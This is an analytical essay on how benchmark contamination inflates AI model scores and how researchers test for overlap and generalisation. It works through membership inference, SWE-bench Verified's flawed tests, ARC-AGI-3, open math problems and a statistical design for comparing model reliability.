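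It is harder to say how much of METR's trend comes from practice on easily scored tasks. In the discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a commenter guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that developers can use for reinforcement learning, and every seven months on more realistic ones. Later figures are close to this guess. METR's newer estimate of the doubling time is 131 days, or just over four months, and the failure rate in OpenAI's research halved in about seven months under the constant-hazard model. If all of the difference came from practice on test-like tasks, that practice would account for nearly two fifths of the growth in METR's horizons. This figure is very rough, because fitting a Weibull curve to the same OpenAI data gives faster growth than METR's, which would leave no difference to explain.

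## Can anyone check for overlap when the training data is secret?

Spiesberger and colleagues could count duplicates in Olmo 3's training data because its developers had published that data. The companies behind the leading closed models keep theirs secret, so outsiders can only rely on what they disclose or look for signs in a model's behaviour that it was trained on the test.

### What developers disclose

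Developers usually describe a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, is over 200 pages long and covers the training data in one paragraph. It describes "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It also names Anthropic's web crawler, mentions removing duplicates and filtering, and gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, from June, has almost the same wording, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in November's card. OpenAI discloses about as little. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company credit for naming its crawler but none for its main public datasets, which OpenAI does not identify.

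Readers can't tell from such a paragraph whether a benchmark is in the training data. Removing duplicates still leaves one copy of each text, including any test questions. Anthropic's paragraph doesn't give the size of the corpus, which test sets the company searched for, or how many matches it deleted. Synthetic data can also cause contamination, because the model that wrote it may have learned test questions and reworded them.

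Anthropic disclosed more about its checks in the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary by the GitHub user hugobowne, Anthropic considers some leakage inevitable despite its filters. It therefore has a Claude model compare each SWE-bench answer with the official repair and rate, from 0 to 1, how likely the answer is to come from memory. The check is sensible, but outsiders cannot verify its accuracy, and a matching answer may not come from memory, since two programmers working separately may well write the same three-line repair.

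Developers give several reasons for secrecy. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4's training data in 2023. When it published a measure of its pretraining progress in November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where the company stands. Mowshowitz thinks securities law could plausibly stop Anthropic from releasing similar figures so soon after its stock-market listing. Copyright gives developers another motive, since people who found their work in a public list of sources might sue. These reasons for withholding the data are much weaker arguments against publishing how many items from each benchmark the developer found in it.

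### Is the text too familiar?

Membership inference tests whether a model gives a text a suspiciously high probability. The tester feeds in the text and records the probability that the model assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. A well-known version, Min-K% Prob, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses only the least probable tokens, often the lowest 20%:

score = average of ln p over the 20% of tokens with the lowest p

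Most new text contains a few tokens that are hard to predict, such as a surname or an odd number. In a question about a train that leaves at 9:40, a model that wasn't trained on the question might give "40" a probability of 2%, while one that has memorised it might give 90%. High probabilities for such tokens therefore suggest that the model was trained on the text.

The early evidence for this method came from comparing Wikipedia pages written before a model's training with pages written afterwards. But the newer pages also differ in subject and style. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Das and colleagues in which simple programs with no access to the model told such groups apart better than the published methods did.

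Banaei and colleagues removed this flaw with a randomised experiment. They made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to train on. They then repeated an official 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open-data model, with the chosen documents inserted. The released model served as the comparison, because it had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions.

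The table shows the results for 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the chosen document once. The AUC is the chance that a test ranks a seen document above an unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column gives the number of matched pairs a tester would need for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a whole collection.

| Model used for comparison | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
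| None (Min-K% Prob) | 0.527 | – |
| The same model before this stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |

Without a comparison model, the tests are barely better than guessing. If the tester accepts false alarms on 1% of unseen documents, no test catches more than 1.6% of the seen ones. Even a comparison with the exact twin, which no outsider would have, catches only 3.8%. At these rates, if 200 out of 100,000 documents were in the training data, the twin comparison would correctly flag about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

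Repeated texts are easier to detect. The twin comparison caught 6% of scientific papers after one copy, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though each figure for repeated copies comes from only about 100 pairs. Short, formulaic texts are also easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each source, the comparison caught only 5.5% of papers but 52% of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and many test questions look more like the posts.

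The last column of the table also gives some hope of detecting overlap with benchmarks, because a tester can pool the evidence from hundreds of items. But pooling requires unseen items that closely match the published ones and a good comparison model. An outsider studying a closed model doesn't have that comparison model, and usually can't get the token probabilities either.

A test for overlap needs matched items that the model hasn't trained on, because training on similar text can look like training on the text itself. When Banaei and colleagues trained a model on some papers, the natural-log probability of papers they had left out also rose, by 0.042 per token. Inserting a paper into the training data added only another 0.023. Without matched unseen papers for comparison, a tester could easily conclude that a paper was in the training data when it wasn't.

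### Does the published order matter?

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) describes a test that doesn't need a comparison model. Suppose a benchmark's file lists 1,000 questions in an arbitrary order. The tester calculates the probability that the model assigns to the file as published, then does the same for 99 random shuffles. If the model never saw the file, the published order has only a one in 100 chance of being the most probable. If it is the most probable, the model has probably trained on the file. For long files, the tester splits the questions into blocks and compares the orders within each block.

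This test is especially useful because its false-alarm rate is known in advance. When Oren and colleagues planted test sets in the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, they could detect sets that appeared only a few times. When they applied the test to Llama 2, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

The test works only if the order is arbitrary and the questions entered the training data together, in that order. A developer who shuffles the questions defeats the test unintentionally, as do forum users who discuss the questions one at a time. The test also requires token probabilities, so it can't be used on most closed models.

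### The case of SWE-bench Verified

A completion test gives the model part of a test item and checks whether it can supply the rest. It doesn't need token probabilities, so outsiders can use it on closed models. The best-documented example is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), which explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped create.

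SWE-bench takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a real bug and the code as it was before the fix. It succeeds if its own fix passes tests it cannot see. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the agents or the problems were the cause.

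At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, which the description never names, so an agent that fixes the bug but picks another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description never mentioned. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests check for three.

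If nobody could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Yet Anthropic's June card reports a score of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, so it must have passed nearly 60 of them. Some of the faults may be less serious than the reviewers thought, and a strong model may sometimes guess a hidden requirement from the surrounding code, but it may also have memorized the official fix.

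OpenAI had already seen signs of this in its model GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem's description, official fix and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each reply. One AI judge rated how much the questioned model had revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. People reviewed the strongest cases that OpenAI published.

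All three models could reproduce some of the material. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition the repair added, including a check on the password that the fragment didn't mention. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of its description and the repair, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced four lines of code and the comment above them word for word. This last example is weaker evidence because the repair deleted those lines, so an agent taking the test would receive them anyway as part of the project's original code.

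The models could have learned these repairs without training on the benchmark, because later versions of Django and its public change records contain them. A developer could remove every copy of SWE-bench from its training data and still leave most of the answers in it. To remove them all, it would have to delete the later history of some of the most widely used Python software, which would make the model worse at programming.

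OpenAI's examples prove that models had seen some of the problems, but they don't show how much this raised the models' scores. OpenAI did not publish the share of problems that each model could recall. It also did not run a comparison on repairs written after the models' training, which would have shown how often persistent questioning produces a correct answer by guesswork. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to succeed on problems they have seen, because they know what the incomplete descriptions leave out. Exposure and faulty tests are therefore worse in combination, since a faulty test penalises an agent that solves the problem by reasoning and rewards one that remembers the official solution.

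OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, which has larger repairs that involve several files. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of recall on Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on Pro, 15 points below its score on Verified, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.2%, 26 points below. Those gaps don't measure contamination, since Pro is also harder. Anthropic still reported both benchmarks in June, but the capabilities section of its September card lists Pro but not Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks models' scores, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

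### Comparing scores on rewritten questions

Performance tests look for the effect of contamination instead of its traces. ConStat, a method that Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev published in 2024, compares a model's score on a benchmark with its score on a reference test. The reference can be a rewording of the same questions, a set of new questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same skill. Because the reference may be easier or harder than the original, the method uses a group of other models to estimate what score to expect:

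excess = actual benchmark score − score expected from the reference test

Suppose other models that score 60% on the reworded questions typically score about 65% on the originals. A model that scores 60% on the reworded questions but 78% on the originals has an excess of 13 points. ConStat resamples the questions and models many times to estimate how often an excess this large would arise by chance. Dekoninck and colleagues reported high levels of contamination in several popular open models, including versions of Llama and Mistral.

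These tests need only a model's answers, so they work on closed models, and they estimate the quantity users care about. But they assume that the other models were not trained on the benchmark. If every developer has trained on it, the expected score is already inflated, and no model stands out.

The choice of reference test also determines what ConStat can detect. In the MuSR experiment, training on half the murder mysteries raised scores just as much on the other half, so a reference test of new mysteries would not have revealed the contamination. Only a different benchmark could, but a gap between two benchmarks is harder to interpret because a model may really be better at one skill than the other.

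### Why a clean result proves little

Membership inference, the ordering test and completion tests all depend on the exact wording of the benchmark. A model trained on a semantic duplicate may not have been trained on that wording, so it won't necessarily give the wording a high probability, assign a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to other orders, or complete a question from its opening. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore consider memorisation tests unlikely to capture the effect of semantic duplicates and prefer to search the training data itself.

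Tests for exact copies also miss a lot. Suppose a tester has the exact twin of a model and checks 500 questions, 50 of which appeared once in the training data. With the error rates that Banaei and colleagues found, the tester should expect 6.4 flagged questions, compared with 5 for a clean model. That difference is far too small to notice, even though a tenth of the benchmark is contaminated.

Traces also fade with further training. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted near the start of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect at the end. Fading can be harmless, since Bordt and colleagues found that models that forget a question may also lose the advantage it gave them. But a model could forget the wording of a solution and still be able to use its method.

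These tests can give convincing evidence of overlap, particularly when the ordering test is positive or a model recites an unpredictable detail. If a test finds nothing, there may still be overlap that it missed or that it wasn't designed to detect.

### Prediction error on private text

In November, OpenAI proposed another approach, measuring how well models predict text that developers have kept out of the training data. The proposal was meant to give companies a common measure for agreeing on safety limits, but it is also relevant to contamination. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens of the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

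According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on it, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce major results in mathematics about 0.76. This means that the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model. Memorised benchmark answers can't easily explain this rise, because they don't help a model predict a company's private code.

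The main worry is how little held-out text there is. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits this, and that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the published curve may be a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. Suppose the average error per file has a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 independent files, the margin of error on a model's score is about 0.06 either way, twice the difference between 0.79 and 0.76. With 10,000 files it is 0.006. Comparing two models on the same files removes much of this noise, since a difficult file is usually difficult for both. Reusing a small test creates a different problem, because a company that keeps choosing the model designs that do best on the same few files will gradually favour designs that suit those files.

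Comparisons between companies are also difficult. Models divide text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens has more to predict at each one. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Microsoft could directly compare its MAI-2 model, which scored 0.819, because the model uses OpenAI's tokens and Microsoft has access to the same test. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests measuring error per byte of text instead, which wouldn't depend on tokens. But each additional company that receives the test text increases the risk that it will leak into training data.

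The measure is also of little use for judging how reliable agents are. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's curve, though METR's time horizons grew many times over between the two. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites researchers at Google DeepMind, who object that a low score doesn't prove a model's answers are accurate. And since outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's code, they can't check whether the training data contained near-copies of it.

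### What would allow checking

The most thorough solution is a confidential audit. An auditor would search the developer's training data for texts with the same meaning as a set of test items and publish only the number of matches. Companies already give outsiders confidential access for other purposes. For example, METR tested an unreleased Anthropic model and published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

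Checking for overlap would take a manageable amount of computing. Spiesberger and colleagues took about two days on eight H100 chips to convert 260 gigabytes of text into a form they could search by meaning. At that rate, converting a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, or roughly 160 terabytes, would take 1,000 such chips about ten days. An AI judge would then have to read the closest matches, but the total computing would still be small compared with what it takes to train a leading model.

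A searchable index of the training data would let more people check for overlap. A user would submit a passage and get back the number of matches, without seeing the documents. The Allen Institute for AI already offers a tool, OLMoTrace, that finds word-for-word matches between its models' output and their training data. A closed developer would have to limit queries so that nobody could reconstruct its corpus, and users would hesitate to submit private test questions to the company they were checking. The index would also need to search by meaning, because exact matching misses semantic duplicates.

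The easiest step would be for developers to publish overlap reports. For each benchmark, the developer would state how it searched the training data, how many items had exact or semantic duplicates there, and how the model scored on items with duplicates and on items without them. OpenAI did something like this for exact matches in its 2020 paper on GPT-3. Readers would have to trust the developer's search, though an auditor could check it by repeating it on a random sample of the training data. A high score on the items without duplicates could still come from practice on similar ones.

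Benchmark designers can also help. OpenAI recommends putting published tests behind passwords and marking them with canary strings, unique sequences of characters that developers can search for and filter out. Designers could also use Banaei and colleagues' method of writing questions in matched pairs and tossing a coin to decide which of each pair to publish. If models later did better on the published questions, the gap would show the effect of exposure to those particular questions.

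## Which tests can show that a model has generalised?

Researchers can choose test items that memory or practice would do little to solve, instead of looking for signs that a model has seen the test. Each way of choosing items rules out some explanations for a high score but not others.

| Test items | What they rule out | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| New questions in the style of an old test | Memory of the old questions | Practice on questions of that kind |
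| Old questions with new names and numbers | Memory of the old answers | Memory of the methods |
| Questions written after training | Exact copies in the training data | Near-equivalents written earlier |
| Private games unlike the published ones | Practice on the published games | Practice on similar games that a developer made |
| Problems nobody had solved | Memory of a solution | Many failed attempts behind each success |

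### New questions in an old style

In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI made GSM1k, a set of mathematics word problems closely modelled on an existing set, GSM8K (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). Annotators looked at three GSM8K questions and wrote new ones of similar difficulty, without help from a language model. Of 2,108 new problems, 1,205 remained after quality checks and a final selection that matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

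A lower score on the new questions would mean little if they were harder. When people saw four old questions and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.4 new questions in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

Models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new questions, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no gap. For a model that scores about 80%, chance could produce a gap of up to 3 points on tests of this size, so it could explain the smallest gaps but not the largest.

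A model without a gap may still have trained on the old questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the best models either had cleaner training data or could solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. They lean towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even models with a gap had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 did 6 points worse on the new questions but still solved over half of them.

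Later models have made this comparison less useful. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) lists GSM8K among the tests that recent models have largely saturated, meaning they answer almost every question correctly. GSM1k also couldn't detect shallow generalisation, because its questions were written to imitate GSM8K's. Practice on school word problems would raise both scores, just as practice on murder mysteries raised scores on both halves of MuSR.

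### Old questions with new numbers

An easier approach is to alter the existing questions. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. For example, a template for a question about a train that leaves at 9:40 and takes 95 minutes would let both numbers vary. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the altered ones. GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

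In a related test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, and the models' success rate fell by up to 65%. They suspected that models reproduce reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They emphasise how much scores varied between the 50 altered sets, with the model Gemma2-9B scoring over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. But a pupil who understood every question and made careless slips on 20% of them would typically show a gap of about 18 points across 50 sets of 100 questions. The variation shows that a model makes mistakes, which was already clear from its average score.

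The drop from the original questions is better evidence of memorisation. However, all 25 models took the same 100 questions, so if the original numbers happened to be slightly easier than the new ones, most of the models would have scored lower on the new ones.

Altered questions also test very little that is new. Zhang and colleagues object that changing the numbers covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems, and Balunovic and colleagues argue that the altered problems still need the same reasoning. A model that had memorised a method for each of the 100 questions would pass. A large drop in score is therefore evidence of memorisation, but a model whose score holds up has not been shown to generalise. Researchers still use rewording to expose memorisation, as in the 2026 study of Llama 2.

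### Questions written after training

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended, so *LiveCodeBench* (2024) keeps adding new programming problems. It found signs of contamination, as well as possible overfitting to the older coding benchmark HumanEval.

MathArena does the same with mathematics competitions. Balunovic and colleagues tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, usually within hours or days of each competition. They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a competition for strong American school students. They adjusted for differences in difficulty using human contestants' results, assuming that contestants at a given percentile are equally good each year.

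Many models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 AIME than their 2025 scores predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B did about 40 points better. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, a less famous competition. This pattern fits contamination, since people repost and discuss the AIME more widely.

However, a new question may closely resemble an old one, as Leech noted of at least 3 of 15 AIME 2025 questions. Balunovic and colleagues searched for variants of all 30 questions from that year's two exams and found them for eight. The first question asks in which number bases 17 divides 97. Someone had already asked nearly the same question on Quora, with the division written in algebra. Both can be solved by finding the divisors of 56.

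Balunovic and colleagues say that most of the eight were easy and didn't affect the overall results. This is plausible for strong models. If a model would have solved 80% of them anyway and the variants raised this to 100%, its overall AIME score would rise by about 5 points. The effect could be much larger for a weak model, or in a field where most new tasks resemble old ones.

### Private games and public practice

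Keeping test items private gives little protection if they are very similar to published ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this undermined the foundation's two earlier tests, in which a model must find the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. A developer can have a model generate and solve new puzzles of this type, check the answers automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After training on millions of such puzzles, a model finds little that is new in the private ones.

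The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. The instructions hadn't explained which number stood for which colour, but the model used the correct code.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover what its actions do and how to win. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and mostly work differently. The foundation used only games that at least two out of ten people completed at the first attempt. The score for each completed level is

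(human actions / agent's actions)²

with a cap for agents that are much faster than people. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, so a low score can reflect slow learning as well as failure. In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

Scores on the public games are almost worthless as evidence of generalisation. The foundation showed this by releasing a program that replays human moves and scores 100% on them. Software written with knowledge of some games can also give a model strategies that don't work on others. With one such setup, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation therefore leaves public-game scores off its official leaderboard.

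The adapted setup behind the recent record scores is different because it contains no advice about the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software kept brief notes on the model's earlier moves but discarded its private reasoning after every action. It also deleted the model's oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

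ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on 55 private games with the standard software and 99.9% with the adapted version. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The 100% score is evidence that the model can learn unfamiliar games, since remembering its own reasoning gives it no information about a game it hasn't played. But the score isn't comparable with those from March, which came from the standard software. The fair comparison is between less than 1% and 70.3%, which is still a very large rise for eight months.

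Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. ARC Prize tries to discount scores from systems trained on large numbers of imitation games, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to identify them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive and says the key question is how robust its ability is. ARC Prize also points out that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. A perfect score doesn't prove perfect reliability either, because a model that fails 5% of such games would still complete 55 in a row about 6% of the time.

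### Problems nobody had solved

A model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody knew. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than from 1992 to 2025.

Researchers still have to check that a problem was unsolved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier without anyone updating the list. An overlooked solution is much less likely for the 100 most-discussed problems, which many experts follow closely. A model's proof could also draw on unpublished work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone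 Freaked Out* reports that an academic suggested OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI denies this.

Although these doubts apply to individual cases, the results taken together are the strongest available evidence that models can go beyond their training data. The proofs may combine familiar techniques, as human mathematicians also do, but nobody had found the combinations that worked in these cases.

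The results are much weaker evidence of reliability, because mathematicians and proof-checking programs can reject bad proofs. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. Over 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The public would see a correct proof and none of the roughly 297 failures. Such a model has a high pass@k, but someone who relies on every result needs a high pass^k.

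OpenAI's October 2026 release shows roughly how often its model failed. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. If each group counts as one solved problem, the success rate was about 9%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) adds that 127 of the 372 groups came with computer-checkable proofs, and that OpenAI has not said which problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts without such proofs.

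A 9% success rate on problems that had defeated experts doesn't mean that the model would fail at 91% of ordinary work. The model may even be highly reliable at each step. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and one uncorrected error ruins it. A 9% success rate would then require each step to be right about 99.8% of the time. If most failures came from not finding the right idea, per-step reliability would be even higher. But the 1,000 steps are only an assumption, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about the failed attempts to calculate the real per-step reliability.

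Testing models on a list of problems chosen in advance would make their failures visible. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project includes such a list of unsolved problems, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. Researchers could give every new model the same number of attempts at each problem and publish all the results. Each problem would test novelty only until someone published its solution.

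### Control benchmarks and open data

Most of these tests don't show whether a model has become better at a skill or only at one kind of test question. A control benchmark can help to distinguish the two. If a model's score rises on one coding benchmark and on another with different authors and a different format, it has probably become better at coding. If only the first score rises, practice on that kind of question is a more likely explanation.

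The control has to be able to show an improvement, so it doesn't work if the model scores close to chance, as Olmo 3 did on the control for MuSR, or already gets nearly everything right. It also has to test the same skill, so science questions were a poor control for logic puzzles. Developers may train for well-known controls too, so several obscure ones are better than one famous one.

Models with open training data allow a stronger test, because researchers can check that the training and test data are separate. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that for language models "true hold-out has never been tried". Even their own search covered only a small sample of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus.

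If researchers could search the whole training corpus, they could choose half the items in a benchmark at random, delete every duplicate of those items from the corpus, including semantic duplicates, and train a model on the rest. Any difference in the model's success between the two halves would show how much duplicates of particular items had helped. Random choice is important because easy items are more likely to have duplicates, so researchers who simply compared items with and without duplicates would mistake some of the difference in difficulty for an effect of training.

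To measure the effect of practice on that kind of question, they would also have to train a model without any similar material. This is expensive, and the result would apply most directly to the model they trained. Closed models are larger and have different training data, so the experiment could show how generalisation works but couldn't confirm that a particular closed model's score reflects it.

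### A test of one claim

Suppose someone claims that model B is more reliable than model A on unfamiliar two-hour tasks. The most useful measure for a person who hands over a new task once is each model's success rate when working without help.

**Tasks.** The testers ask 100 professionals for one task each, taken from private work that arose after both models' training ended. No two tasks come from the same project. Three qualified people who are new to the project attempt each task, and the testers keep it only if it takes them about two hours. The testers drop a task if they find a near-equivalent on the web or in an open training corpus. They also check that the scoring accepts every correct solution, to avoid the scoring faults of SWE-bench Verified.

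As a control, both models also attempt 100 two-hour tasks of familiar kinds, such as repairing well-known Python projects. If B leads on these but not on the unfamiliar tasks, its advantage probably comes from training on similar tasks. Both models use the same software and budget. The testers then repeat the comparison with the software that each developer recommends, because the ARC-AGI-3 results show that the choice of software can matter a lot.

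**Repeats.** Each model attempts every task five times, starting afresh each time. This makes 500 runs per model on the unfamiliar tasks, but the results are much less precise than 500 different tasks would give. The 95% margin of error on a success rate is

1.96 × √( s(1 − s)/n × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) )

Here s is the success rate, n is the number of tasks, k is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. The value of ρ is 0 if the model has the same chance of success on every task, and 1 if it always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

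GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest a realistic value for ρ. Among tasks near its time horizon, the model always solved about a third and never solved another third. If it solved the rest half the time, s is 50% and ρ is two thirds.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±8.4 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | ±8.0 points |
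| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±4.4 points |

More runs give a more precise estimate of how a model does on these 100 tasks and show whether its success on a task is dependable. But they don't replace new tasks, because they can't correct for bad luck in the choice of tasks. Another 100 might include more that the model never solves.

Published margins of error often don't account for this. Balunovic and colleagues gave each model four attempts at each problem and treated all the answers as independent. This gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 67.5% ± 8.4 points on HMMT's 30 problems. If its four answers to each problem had always agreed, the margin for problems of that kind in general would have been ±16.8 points.

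**Sample size.** Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because many tasks will be hard for both. The testers subtract A's success rate from B's on each task and average the differences. If both models resemble the GPT-5 example and their chances of success have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks, the margin of error on B's lead is about 6 points, compared with about 12 if each model had different tasks. With 100 shared tasks, the test would detect a true lead of 9 points about 80% of the time. Detecting a 5-point lead equally often would take more than 300 tasks.

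To check whether the lead could be luck, the testers can use a permutation test, as MathArena does. For each task, they toss a coin, swap the two models' results if it lands heads, and then recalculate the lead across all tasks. They repeat this thousands of times and count how often the lead is at least as large as the real one. They must swap all five runs of a task together, or the test will wrongly treat the runs as independent.

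**Refutation.** Before running the test, the testers choose the smallest lead that would matter, say 5 points. If the whole 95% interval for B's lead on unfamiliar tasks is below 5 points, the result refutes the claim that B is more reliable by a useful amount. If the whole interval is above zero, the result supports the claim that B is more reliable. With a margin of error of 6 points, a result that put B 2 points behind A would refute the first claim, and a 12-point lead for B would support both. A 4-point lead would settle neither claim, and the testers would need more tasks.

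The testers should also report pass^5. B could have a higher success rate than A because it sometimes solves tasks that A never solves, yet still occasionally fail tasks that A always gets right. Someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every day might be better off with A.

Even a clear win for B wouldn't show that it can work unsupervised. B would have to complete about 150 different tasks without failing to show, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds on at least 98% of such tasks.
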